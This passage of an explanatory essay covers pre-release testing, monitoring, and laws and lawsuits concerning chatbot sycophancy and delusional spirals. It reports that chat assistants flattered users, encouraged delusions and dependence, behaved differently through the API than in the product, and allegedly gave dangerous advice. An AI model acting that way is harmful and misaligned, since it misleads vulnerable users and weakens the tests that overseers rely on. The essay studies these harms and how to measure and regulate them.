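Users therefore have real but limited power over developers. In August 2025, just after a major launch, many users objected, and those who paid could cancel their subscriptions. Six months later, just 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o, though that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. This influence doesn't depend on ratings, because a developer could ignore every thumbs-up in training and still bring back an agreeable model to keep its customers.

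### Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

Developers and researchers usually test models through an API, an interface that lets software send messages to a model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between a model's behaviour through the API and in the chat product. An assistant could therefore pass an automated test and still behave differently for the public. The product can also change without a new model, as ChatGPT did when OpenAI edited its system prompt in April 2025. Auditors would therefore need to repeat their tests.

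The audit also found that conversations with almost the same overall level of a behaviour could develop very differently. Suppose one assistant flatters in its first five replies and then becomes balanced, while another starts out balanced and flatters in its last five. Their averages are the same, but only the second is getting worse. A release test should therefore report how the behaviour changes from turn to turn. Measured this way, even the updated models showed substantial levels of harmful behaviour.

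Companies have started to publish some results of this kind in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Since GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's cards have included tests for emotional reliance. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, from the same month, covers sycophancy and encouragement of users' delusions in simulated conversations. Because these tests measure what the model says, they can't show whether real users become more dependent on it.

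Rare harms are also hard to find before release. Anthropic found severe potential for people to act against their own values in about one conversation in 6,000. At that rate, a company that tested 1,000 ordinary conversations would have an 85% chance of seeing no such case. It would need about 18,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Testers can search for these harms deliberately, as most of these studies do, but then they learn little about how often the harms occur in everyday use.

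Monitoring real conversations could fill that gap. Stanford HAI reports that Moore and colleagues want companies to measure delusional spirals before release and use filters to detect them afterwards. Privacy is an obstacle, because a filter that looks for gradual change has to read much more than the latest message.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in a delusional spiral, and a filter detects 90% of these users but also flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so about 11 out of 12 flags would be wrong. Locking accounts or alerting relatives in response to these flags would harm many people who were fine. Having a fresh copy of the model review the assistant's next reply would do much less damage when the filter is wrong.

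### Laws and lawsuits

California's companion chatbot law took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs through humanlike conversation. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must also provide a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that the user should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

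An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to take steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, which is close to a ban on variable schedules of reinforcement. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the law. It might have done little about sycophancy anyway, since an assistant that praises every message is predictable. The rules on disclosure and breaks don't require an assistant to disagree with a user who is wrong.

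In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI services that covered more of the loop between users and models. The draft called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and prohibited companies from designing services to replace social contact or make users dependent. It also barred companies from training models on users' conversations without separate consent. The consent rule would directly limit users' influence on the model's weights, though its effect would depend on how many users agreed.

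U.S. states have also turned to the courts. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on 14 October. As Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI, which also faces more than a dozen private suits, says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

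Filing a complaint doesn't establish that these allegations are true. The research on chat logs makes some of them plausible, but it can't show whether a particular person would have come to harm without the chatbot, or what OpenAI knew at the time. The lawsuits may produce better evidence of what OpenAI knew, because courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. Those documents might show how OpenAI weighed complaints about flattery against the number of users who came back.
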